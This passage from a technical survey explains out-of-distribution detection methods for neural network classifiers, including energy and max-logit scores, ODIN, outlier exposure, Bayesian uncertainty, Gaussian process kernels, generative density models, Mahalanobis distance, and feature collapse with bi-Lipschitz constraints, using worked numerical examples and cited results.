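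Liu and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs, but this is doubtful for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same constant to all the logits for an input changes the energy but not the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss therefore cannot force the energy to follow the density. A more plausible reason for the score's success is that familiar images activate more features, as they did in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment.

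Both scores leave the network and its predictions unchanged, but they don't solve the problem of very distant inputs. In the table, x = 10 looks far more familiar than x = 1 under both scores.

The gains first reported for these methods were uneven. In 2019, max-logit raised the average AUROC of a network trained on photographs of scenes from 76% to 86%. Much of this gain came from computer-generated blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. For photographs of other kinds of scenes, it rose only from 61% to 64%. In 2020, the energy score cut the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%, but it raised the average AUROC by only one point and lowered the AUROC on two of the six OOD datasets.

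Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 critique of OOD detection, which tested 14 ImageNet classifiers. On close-up photographs of textures, max-logit beat the MSP for all 14, and the average FPR@95 fell from 60% to 49%. On ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, max-logit did worse than the MSP for most of the classifiers. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, accepted 80% of these images with max-logit and 77% with the MSP, though the largest classifier improved from 56% with the MSP to 45% with max-logit. On striped textures, all the logit-based scores they tried were close to chance.

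They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the MSP, max-logit and energy scores each accepted about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions too, so none of them distinguished the caption pairs from familiar ones.

Some classes also receive larger raw logits than others, even on ordinary inputs, so a high score may reflect the class more than the input. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct this by subtracting each class's average logit on in-distribution data before computing the energy. If dog logits average 6 and cat logits average 4, a cat logit of 6 then counts for more than a dog logit of 7.

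### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together and lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling as a simple and often very effective way to improve calibration. A developer chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels of held-out in-distribution examples most probable. This temperature is usually above 1 because classifiers are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

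Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used much higher temperatures, up to 1,000, for OOD detection in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their detector, ODIN, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T can change how the MSP ranks inputs if the network has three or more classes, but not if it has two. Suppose one image has logits of (6, 5, −4) for dog, cat and truck, and another has (3, 1, 1). At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second looks more familiar. At T = 10 they are 0.44 and 0.38, and the order reverses. The first image's low truck logit hardly affects its MSP at T = 1 but has more effect at higher temperatures. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have logits like the first image's, probably because some training classes resemble one another while others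 differ greatly. At very high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes both ODIN's success and the inspiration for the max-logit score to this return from probabilities to logits. But temperature scaling recovers only the differences between logits, so the logit pairs (10, 8) and (3, 1) give identical probabilities at any given temperature.

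In its second step, ODIN calculates how the logarithm of the MSP would respond to a change in each pixel value. It then shifts each value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the MSP and runs the network again. The logarithm rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute responses. That sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more than those of OOD images and the two groups separate. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) point out in *IGEOOD* that temperature scaling requires only the network's outputs, whereas the second step requires access to the network's parameters.

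For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops of other photographs as OOD inputs, ODIN cut the FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped much less when the OOD inputs were new classes from the same dataset. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, the FPR@95 fell only from 84% to 81%.

They had also set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune T and ε, which a developer cannot do for inputs nobody has foreseen. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Even so, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removed OOD data from the search for ε.

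The theorem still applies after either step. With T = 1,000, the one-dimensional network reaches a confidence of 0.95 at x = 1,000 instead of x = 1, and its confidence still tends to 1 as x grows. Hein and colleagues add that the second step moves inputs toward higher confidence.

Recent evidence supports using high temperatures, though the size of the benefit varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) reports better detection on wireless data as the temperature rises to 100, while a temperature of 0.1 gave an FPR@95 of 61%. On image classifiers, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a score based directly on the gap between the top logit and the others, which is close to what ODIN measures at high temperatures. This score reduced the FPR@95 by only 2.26% compared with the MSP. Both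 results concern the logits, not ODIN's change to the input.

### Training on chosen outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and trained it further on two collections, the original labeled examples (x, y) and a set of unrelated inputs x′, the outliers. The loss is

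average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when the network divides the probability evenly among the classes. With two classes, the second term is 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5) and 2.31 for (0.99, 0.01). The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detector uses the MSP as before.

For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. The average AUROC rose from 89% to 98% for CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 88% for CIFAR-100. The test inputs came from datasets absent from training, so the improvement extended to outliers from unfamiliar datasets. A classifier of house numbers also became better at detecting emojis as outliers after training with natural photographs as outliers.

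Liu and colleagues later applied the same idea to energy, training the network to give ID images low energy and outliers high energy. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR@95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for the original form of outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. The outliers therefore explicitly stand in for the unknown second source. The method relies on the assumption that whatever distinguishes the outliers from the training data will also distinguish future OOD inputs.

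This assumption holds better for some collections of outliers than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training images with added noise were poor outliers, because the network memorized the noise pattern and didn't get better at detecting anything else. More varied outliers also improved detection, up to a point. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, and outliers from 30 classes gave 85.1%, but adding more classes hardly helped.

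Hein and colleagues had more success with artificial outliers made from smoothed noise. Their CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 85% to 98% on house numbers but stayed at about 85% on CIFAR-100, whose images are much closer to the training data. A stronger version of their training searched near each noise image for the images the network classified most confidently. This raised the median factor by which an input had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became highly confident, but farther from the training data.

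Outliers used in training can also be too different from the inputs the network needs to detect. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images helped little in finding manufacturing defects, which may be subtle.

In 2025, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure still improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of new classes on most of their datasets, but not on MNIST digits, which look quite unlike the photographs they used as outliers. Outlier exposure also lowered the network's accuracy under covariate shift. A later variant, *AOE* (2026), uses a learned temperature to recalibrate the labels assigned to outliers.

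Li and colleagues also tested the assumption about future inputs by giving a network an extra class for outliers. They trained it to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

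## Does uncertainty about the network's weights rise on unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike outlier exposure, Bayesian methods need only the training data. Many weight settings usually fit those data about equally well, so a developer can keep several and compare their predictions on each new input. Whether the predictions disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as many researchers expect, depends on the model.

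### Averaging over weight settings

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed setting. The developer first chooses a prior p(w), often a normal distribution centered on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The Bayesian prediction for a new input is the average of the predictions from all settings of the weights, with each prediction weighted by the posterior probability of its setting.

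Suppose the weights had only three possible settings, with equal prior probabilities, and these gave the training labels probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three settings give a new photograph a cat probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average weighted by the posterior is 0.82. The entropy of that average is 0.68 bits. The entropy of each setting's own prediction is 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.21 bits count as epistemic uncertainty.

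A real network has far too many possible settings for anyone to compute this average exactly. Four approximations are common.

### What the approximations keep and what they cost

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). In the version called Bayes by Backprop, each weight has its own normal distribution, so training has to find a mean and a variance for every weight. It does so by minimizing

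KL(q(w), p(w)) − average over q of log p(D | w)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. The second rewards weights that fit the data. Valdenegro-Toro warns that training takes several times as many passes over the data as usual, because each step uses randomly drawn weights, and that training fails to converge on large models. Giving only the last few layers random weights is faster but makes the uncertainty estimates worse.

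Monte Carlo dropout needs only one ordinary network. During training, dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero on each pass. If the developer leaves it on after training, repeated runs on the same input give different predictions, which one can treat as samples from an approximate posterior, though each sample requires another run.

A deep ensemble typically consists of five separately trained networks. They usually reach different solutions with similar accuracy. Training and using all five takes five times as much computation as training and using one.

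The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over a network's weights as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix describing how sharply the log posterior falls away around those weights. For a network with one weight, if the log posterior peaks at 2 and the Hessian there is 4, the approximation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1/√4 = 0.5.

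The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10 million weights would need 100 trillion entries. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the method's main problem is finding a manageable substitute. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) uses the common shortcut of applying the approximation only to the last layer. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights and a Hessian of about 26 million entries. *Laplace Redux* (2021) reports that Laplace approximations match other ways of approximating the posterior, usually with much less computation.

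| Method | What stands in for the posterior | Extra cost of training | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A simple distribution over the weights, often one normal per weight | More parameters and more passes over the data | One run per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random removal of activations from one network | None if the network already uses dropout | One run per sample |
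| Deep ensemble | A few separately trained solutions | One full training per member | One run per member |
| Laplace approximation | One normal distribution around the trained weights | A calculation of curvature after training | One run per sample, or only the last layer repeated |

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually describe the region around one solution in weight space, while an ensemble covers several solutions but not the region around each.

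More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, and Valdenegro-Toro used small artificial datasets to test whether the estimates from different methods fall as data is added. Ensembles showed the clearest reduction. With Monte Carlo dropout, estimated uncertainty fell on a classification task but stayed about the same on a regression task, where the model predicts a number. No one can check the values themselves, because there is no true amount of model uncertainty to compare them with.

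### Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel

The Bayesian idea works well in a Gaussian process, which places probabilities directly on functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ before any data arrive. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between the two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The constant l is the length scale, which sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. In regression with training inputs X and noise of variance σ², the posterior variance of the function at a new input x\* is

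k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x\*)

where K(X, X) contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it.

With one training point, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula becomes 1 − k(x\*, x)²/1.01. The variance is about 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at one length scale away, 0.98 at two and 1.00 at three. The formula doesn't include the training labels, so once the kernel and noise variance are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

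D'Angelo and Henning point out that the subtracted term resembles kernel density estimation, which estimates a density by adding up small bumps centered on the training examples. Loosely, the uncertainty is a constant minus the density p(x). This resemblance depends on the RBF kernel having the same variance everywhere before training and a covariance that falls with distance. It also applies only to regression, because classification has no such formula.

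### Why other models may not become uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning use a thought experiment to show that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model allows only two hypotheses, g and h, whose predictions differ for every input, such as g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1. If the data come from g, then enough observations between 0 and 1 rule out h. The epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, even at x = 1,000, where there were no observations.

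If one of the two hypotheses is correct, certainty at 1,000 is justified, even though 1,000 is OOD. Disagreement far from the data requires a model that allows many functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for OOD detection as in-distribution data accumulate.

Neural networks can represent a huge range of functions, but whether they avoid this problem depends on how much prior probability each function gets. The architecture and the prior over weights determine those probabilities. D'Angelo and Henning studied this using the known result that a network with a suitable prior becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, helps determine the process's kernel. Exact inference is possible for regression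 in this limit, so a poor approximation to the posterior can't explain the results.

Common architectures turn out to produce kernels without the properties that make the RBF kernel work. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) had already identified both failures in a shorter paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* For a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer, and prior variances of 1, the kernel is

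k(x, x′) = 1 + √(aa′) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where a = 1 + x², a′ = 1 + x′² and cos θ = (1 + xx′)/√(aa′). The variance before training is k(x, x) = 1.5 + x²/2, which is 1.5 at x = 0 and 51.5 at x = 10. The covariance isn't a function of distance either. Between 3 and 0 it is 1.8, while between 3 and 6 it is 10.5.

The uncertainty after training is therefore uneven. With training points at −3 and 3 and the same noise as before, the variance is 0.61 at 0 and 1.01 at 6, although both inputs are three units from the nearest training point. An RBF kernel with length scale 1 gives 1.00 at both. The variance at the training points is only 0.01, so a threshold would still flag both inputs as unfamiliar in this small example.

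The problem is more serious in an experiment with 50 training points arranged in two concentric rings. The center and the space between the rings contain no data, but ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty there, while a model with an RBF kernel did.

D'Angelo and Henning then checked whether real networks, which have finite width, behave the same way. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Even moderately wide networks showed patterns of uncertainty similar to those of infinitely wide ones. A radial basis function network also behaved much like the RBF kernel, although its uncertainty fell for very large inputs.

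The prior over weights also affected uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two different priors on a one-dimensional task. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly. Other researchers have designed priors to produce chosen functions, but they note that these methods need a specified region of inputs. A developer would have to anticipate where the OOD inputs will be, as with outlier exposure.

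### Do the results carry over to images?

These demonstrations use one or two input dimensions, and the evidence from images is less clear. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per pair, and tested them on the other digits and on pictures of clothing. An RBF kernel with length scale 5 had an average AUROC of 89% on other digits and 98% on clothing. The kernel of a one-layer ReLU network had 88% and 99.5%. So the RBF kernel was no better overall, even though it has a theoretical justification that the ReLU kernel lacks.

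D'Angelo and Henning suggest that pixel-by-pixel distance measures image similarity poorly. Some OOD images were closer to the training examples than some real test digits, so no length scale could separate all the OOD images from the test digits. When they searched for the images on which the ReLU kernel was most certain, the results barely looked like digits. They recommend this search as a test because it can expose misplaced certainty that tests on a few chosen OOD datasets would miss.

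Their results show that good detection doesn't follow from Bayesian inference alone. They do not show that Bayesian networks always detect badly.

### The proposed trade-off with generalization

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that staying uncertain far from the data can conflict with predicting well. They compared an RBF kernel with one that allows only periodic functions, using noisy observations of a sine wave. The periodic kernel predicted held-out data better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because a periodic function repeats the pattern it has inside that range.

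The conflict arises because the model assumes the pattern is periodic across all inputs. If the wave does continue, confidence far from the training data is correct, and rejecting those inputs would discard good predictions. If it stops, the model will be confidently wrong, and nothing in the training data will indicate this. One example with a known pattern shows that the conflict can occur, but not how often or how strongly it affects ordinary image classifiers. The difference in error is also uncertain because the reported margins, ±0.008 and ±0.016, overlap.

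### ReLU networks at very large distances

Bayesian methods help with the extreme overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that placing a normal distribution over the weights, even those of the last layer alone, removes this overconfidence.

In the earlier one-dimensional network, for example, the logits differ by 3x. Suppose the slope is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. For very large x, each sampled slope gives the first class a probability near 1 if the slope is positive and near 0 if it is negative. About 84% of the sampled slopes are positive, so the average probability tends to about 0.84.

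A confidence of 0.84 may still be too high for an input nothing like the training data, and with a standard deviation of 1 the limit would be 0.999. In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to the variance growing too slowly. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logits. They add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logits, and far from the data the prediction approaches an even split. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, this result is about inputs very far from the training data, not ordinary photographs of new classes.

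### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

A better approximation to the posterior might still improve detection in practice. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes over the training data. They intended it as a way to study the posterior, not as a practical method.

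The 720 sampled networks gave an AUROC of 85.7% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on SVHN. An ensemble of 50 ordinary networks got 85.3% on both. A detector based on distances between learned features got 88.2% and 99.1%, so it did better than nearly exact Bayesian inference with much less computation. However, Izmailov and colleagues scored each input by the top probability of the averaged prediction. They did not separately measure disagreement between the networks, so their test doesn't show how well epistemic uncertainty works by itself.

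Averaging over the posterior also made the classifier less robust to covariate shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the sampled networks did worse than ensembles and, when the corruption was severe, worse than a single ordinary network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) confirms that Bayesian neural networks are not robust to corrupted images or a change of domain.

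### Errors that all the models share

Models' disagreement can reveal an error only if they make different errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) build on this point in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should include bias, the systematic difference between the average prediction and the truth, because more data or a better model could reduce it. Bias often comes from limited data and from regularization, the techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave bias out.

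Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts 0.2 where the true average is 1.0, and the noise variance is 0.01. The members agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero. If each member also estimates the noise variance from its own errors, it gets 0.8² + 0.01 = 0.65. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty therefore includes 0.64 that is actually epistemic, because it comes from the members' shared error.

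Jiménez and colleagues observed this in an artificial regression task. In one part of the input range, the data had almost no noise, but the function changed rapidly and the networks failed to learn it. A deep ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when they should have been the reverse.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensembles miss part of the variation between possible models. All members train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects random starting weights and other chance features of training, but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of training data. To measure both effects, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The 200 networks varied more than the members of a ten-network ensemble. The other methods they tested also underestimated epistemic uncertainty, including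 ensembles whose members trained on resampled versions of the data.

They therefore recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. High disagreement is evidence that the models lack knowledge, but low disagreement is only weak evidence that they have it. The experiments did not test OOD detection, but the same weakness could affect it, for example if all the models confidently classified a wolf as a dog.

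### Small training sets

Bayesian methods might be most useful when data are scarce, because many weight settings then remain plausible. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They compared ordinary networks with variational networks trained on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and drew 500 weight settings for each variational prediction. The table shows AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets.

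| Score | MNIST, 1,000 examples | CIFAR-10, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 73% | 90% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction, Bayesian | 92% | 91% |
| Mutual information, Bayesian | 90% | 69% |
| Max-logit, ordinary network | 50% | 91% |
| Max-logit of the averaged logits, Bayesian | 94% | 93% |

On MNIST, the Bayesian versions of these scores were much better. Some of the gain may come from better classification, since with 1,000 examples the Bayesian network was 95% accurate and the ordinary one 88%. But with 5,000 examples their accuracies were close, at 98% and 97%, and the entropy score still had an average AUROC of 96% for the Bayesian network and 79% for the ordinary one. The ordinary networks were also unusually weak detectors. With 500 training digits, their max-logit score had an AUROC of 6% on Omniglot's handwritten characters, so it nearly always rated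 them as more familiar than real digits.

On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the gains were only one or two percentage points. Mutual information, the only purely epistemic score in the comparison, performed worst. If the benefit came from measuring lack of knowledge, one would expect this score to benefit most. Averaging over many weight settings can also improve a prediction by reducing errors specific to individual networks, which may explain why the other Bayesian scores did better.

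Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to their prior, which was a simple normal distribution on CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture on MNIST. The two experiments also differed in architecture and pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) provides some support for their explanation. Across its tasks, which included retinal scans, the quality of the posterior approximation affected the uncertainty at least as much as the choice of score.

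## Can distance from the training data be measured inside the network?

D'Angelo and Henning suspected that the RBF kernel did no better than a ReLU kernel on images because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. For example, shifting a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels by one pixel flips every value. If the picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, the shifted copy is √3072 ≈ 55 away from the original, the largest distance possible. A plain gray picture is only half as far from the original, although most people would say it looks much less like the original than the shifted copy does.

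### Density in pixel space

A developer could instead train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, and flag images of low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They used Glow, a reversible network that can exactly calculate the density it assigns to an image, also called the likelihood. They report it in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN's house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house number had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

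The same thing happened with models trained on clothing and tested on digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single color scored best, at 0.59. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers, so the effect is not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have similar average values, but house numbers vary less, so they "sit inside" CIFAR-10 much as Zhang and Wischik's narrow normal distribution sits inside the wide one. For a simplified Glow, they derived the approximation

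average log density of SVHN − average log density of CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3a² + 6.5b² + 14.5c²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three color channels. The network's weights determine a, b and c, and σ² is the variance of the normal distribution onto which Glow maps the images. Since squares are never negative, no choice of weights reverses the order. If this explanation is right, moving pixel values toward middle gray should also raise an image's density, and it did.

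A better density model would not necessarily help. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the exact density is known and show that it can still mislead, because it changes with the coordinates, as in the earlier example of squared brightness. If a reversible function f maps x to z, then

p(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands volume around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can give the points practically any ranking by density. Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, some f exchanges the densities of any two chosen points and leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged.

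They also built a picture in which nearly all pixels are close to black and about one in 1,000 is white. The white pixels stand out, but they have the same density as the black ones because their colors fill a region 1,000 times smaller than the near-black colors do. In a similar case from *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022), a change of variables leaves no low-density region where a search would find the anomalies.

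Comparing two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But the comparison, like the ideal test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, requires a second distribution that nobody knows.

### Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian discriminant analysis

A classifier's learned features are another set of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies to them too. Their advantage is that training has shaped them to reflect differences between classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance there with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the training features spread in each direction. The classifier needs no further training:

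1. Run the N training examples through the network and record the features z of each.
2. For each class c, average the features of its examples to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Average (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all the examples, using each one's own class mean, to get a single covariance matrix Σ.
4. For a new input, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value. The larger it is, the less familiar the input.

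This is a form of Gaussian discriminant analysis, which models the features of each class as a normal distribution. A fuller version gives each class its own covariance Σ_c and a weight ω_c, the share of training examples that belong to it. The density of a new point is then

q(z) = ω₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + ω_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

where N(z; μ, Σ) is the normal density with mean μ and covariance Σ. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, later used this density to adjust a network's estimate of how much evidence it has.

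Suppose a network computes only one feature, which is 1, 2 and 3 for three training cats and 5, 8 and 11 for three training dogs. The class means are 2 and 8, and each class has weight 0.5. The shared variance is 20/6 ≈ 3.33. If each class has its own variance, calculated by dividing its sum of squared deviations by its number of examples minus one, the variance is 1 for cats and 9 for dogs.

| Feature z of the new input | Top class probability, shared variance | Smallest squared Mahalanobis distance | Density q(z), separate variances |
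|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 (cat) | 0 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 (tie) | 2.7 | 0.043 |
| −1 | 0.99998 (cat) | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 20 | almost 1 (dog) | 43.2 | 0.00002 |

The class probabilities in the second column have the same form as a softmax layer applied to the feature. One of them is close to 1 at z = 20, even though that input is far from every training example. The distance is large there and the density is low, so both measures identify the input as unfamiliar. The inputs at 5 and −1 have the same Mahalanobis distance, but q(z) is 14 times higher at 5 because the dogs are more spread out.

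For a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD data, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 90% for the MSP, 94% for the Mahalanobis distance and 97% for ODIN. The Mahalanobis distance reached 99% only after they perturbed the input, much as ODIN does, and combined the scores from several layers, using weights learned by training a small detector on validation examples. The 99% therefore doesn't measure how well distance in the final feature space works by itself.

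### Feature collapse

Distance between features can't identify an unfamiliar input if the network gives it features like those of the training data. Suppose each input is two numbers, and the class depends only on the first. The network can classify perfectly using the first number as its only feature. An input with the same first number as a training example then gets the same feature, even if its second number is a million times larger than any in training.

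This is feature collapse, an extreme result of the filtering that Pearce and colleagues described. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%.

Some training objectives encourage feature collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose features feed into a Gaussian process. Training penalizes the log determinant of the matrix of kernel values. Ignoring noise, the determinant for two training inputs with a kernel value of k between them is 1 − k². It falls from 0.75 at k = 0.5 to 0.19 at k = 0.9, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving the two inputs' features closer together. One such model classified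 CIFAR-10 with 94% accuracy but detected SVHN images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%.

### Limiting how distances change

The proposed cure is to train a network h that approximately preserves distances. For any two inputs x and x′, it should satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. With the upper bound alone, the network could give every input the same features. With the lower bound alone, a little camera noise could push a familiar photograph far from the training features, and the detector would reject it.

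Spectral normalization supplies the upper bound. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, an algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the whole matrix down to bring the norm to c. For example, if a matrix scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, a limit of 0.9 reduces these factors to 0.9 and 0.15. This prevents expansion but makes the second direction shrink even more.

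Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, counteract the shrinking. The layer then computes x + g(x), and in the example, leaving out the activation function, it stretches the two directions by 1.9 and 1.15. More generally, if g multiplies distances by at most α, with α below 1, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. For a network of L − 1 such layers,

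L₁ = (1 − α)^(L−1) and L₂ = (1 + α)^(L−1)

Ten layers with α = 0.1 give bounds of 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.9, the bounds are 10⁻¹⁰ and 613, and the lower one would permit almost complete collapse.

The theorem often doesn't cover networks used in practice. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit c to 3 for their ambiguous digits, but the lower bound needs α below 1. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's activations, can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretching factors of up to about 12 in trained networks, and extended spectral normalization to cover batch normalization. No continuous network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features can satisfy the lower bound for all inputs, because some different inputs must share the same features. The bound could still hold for natural images if they occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions. Hofman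 and colleagues therefore call the resulting networks "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

Tighter bounds aren't always better, either. The distance in the proof is ordinary distance between inputs, so a network that preserved it perfectly would bring back the checkerboard problem. A network that roughly preserves distance can still distort density greatly. If it stretches all 640 directions by 10% near one input and leaves them unchanged near another, the ratio of the two densities changes by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a constrained network's features are good enough for detection.

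### Distance awareness and SNGP

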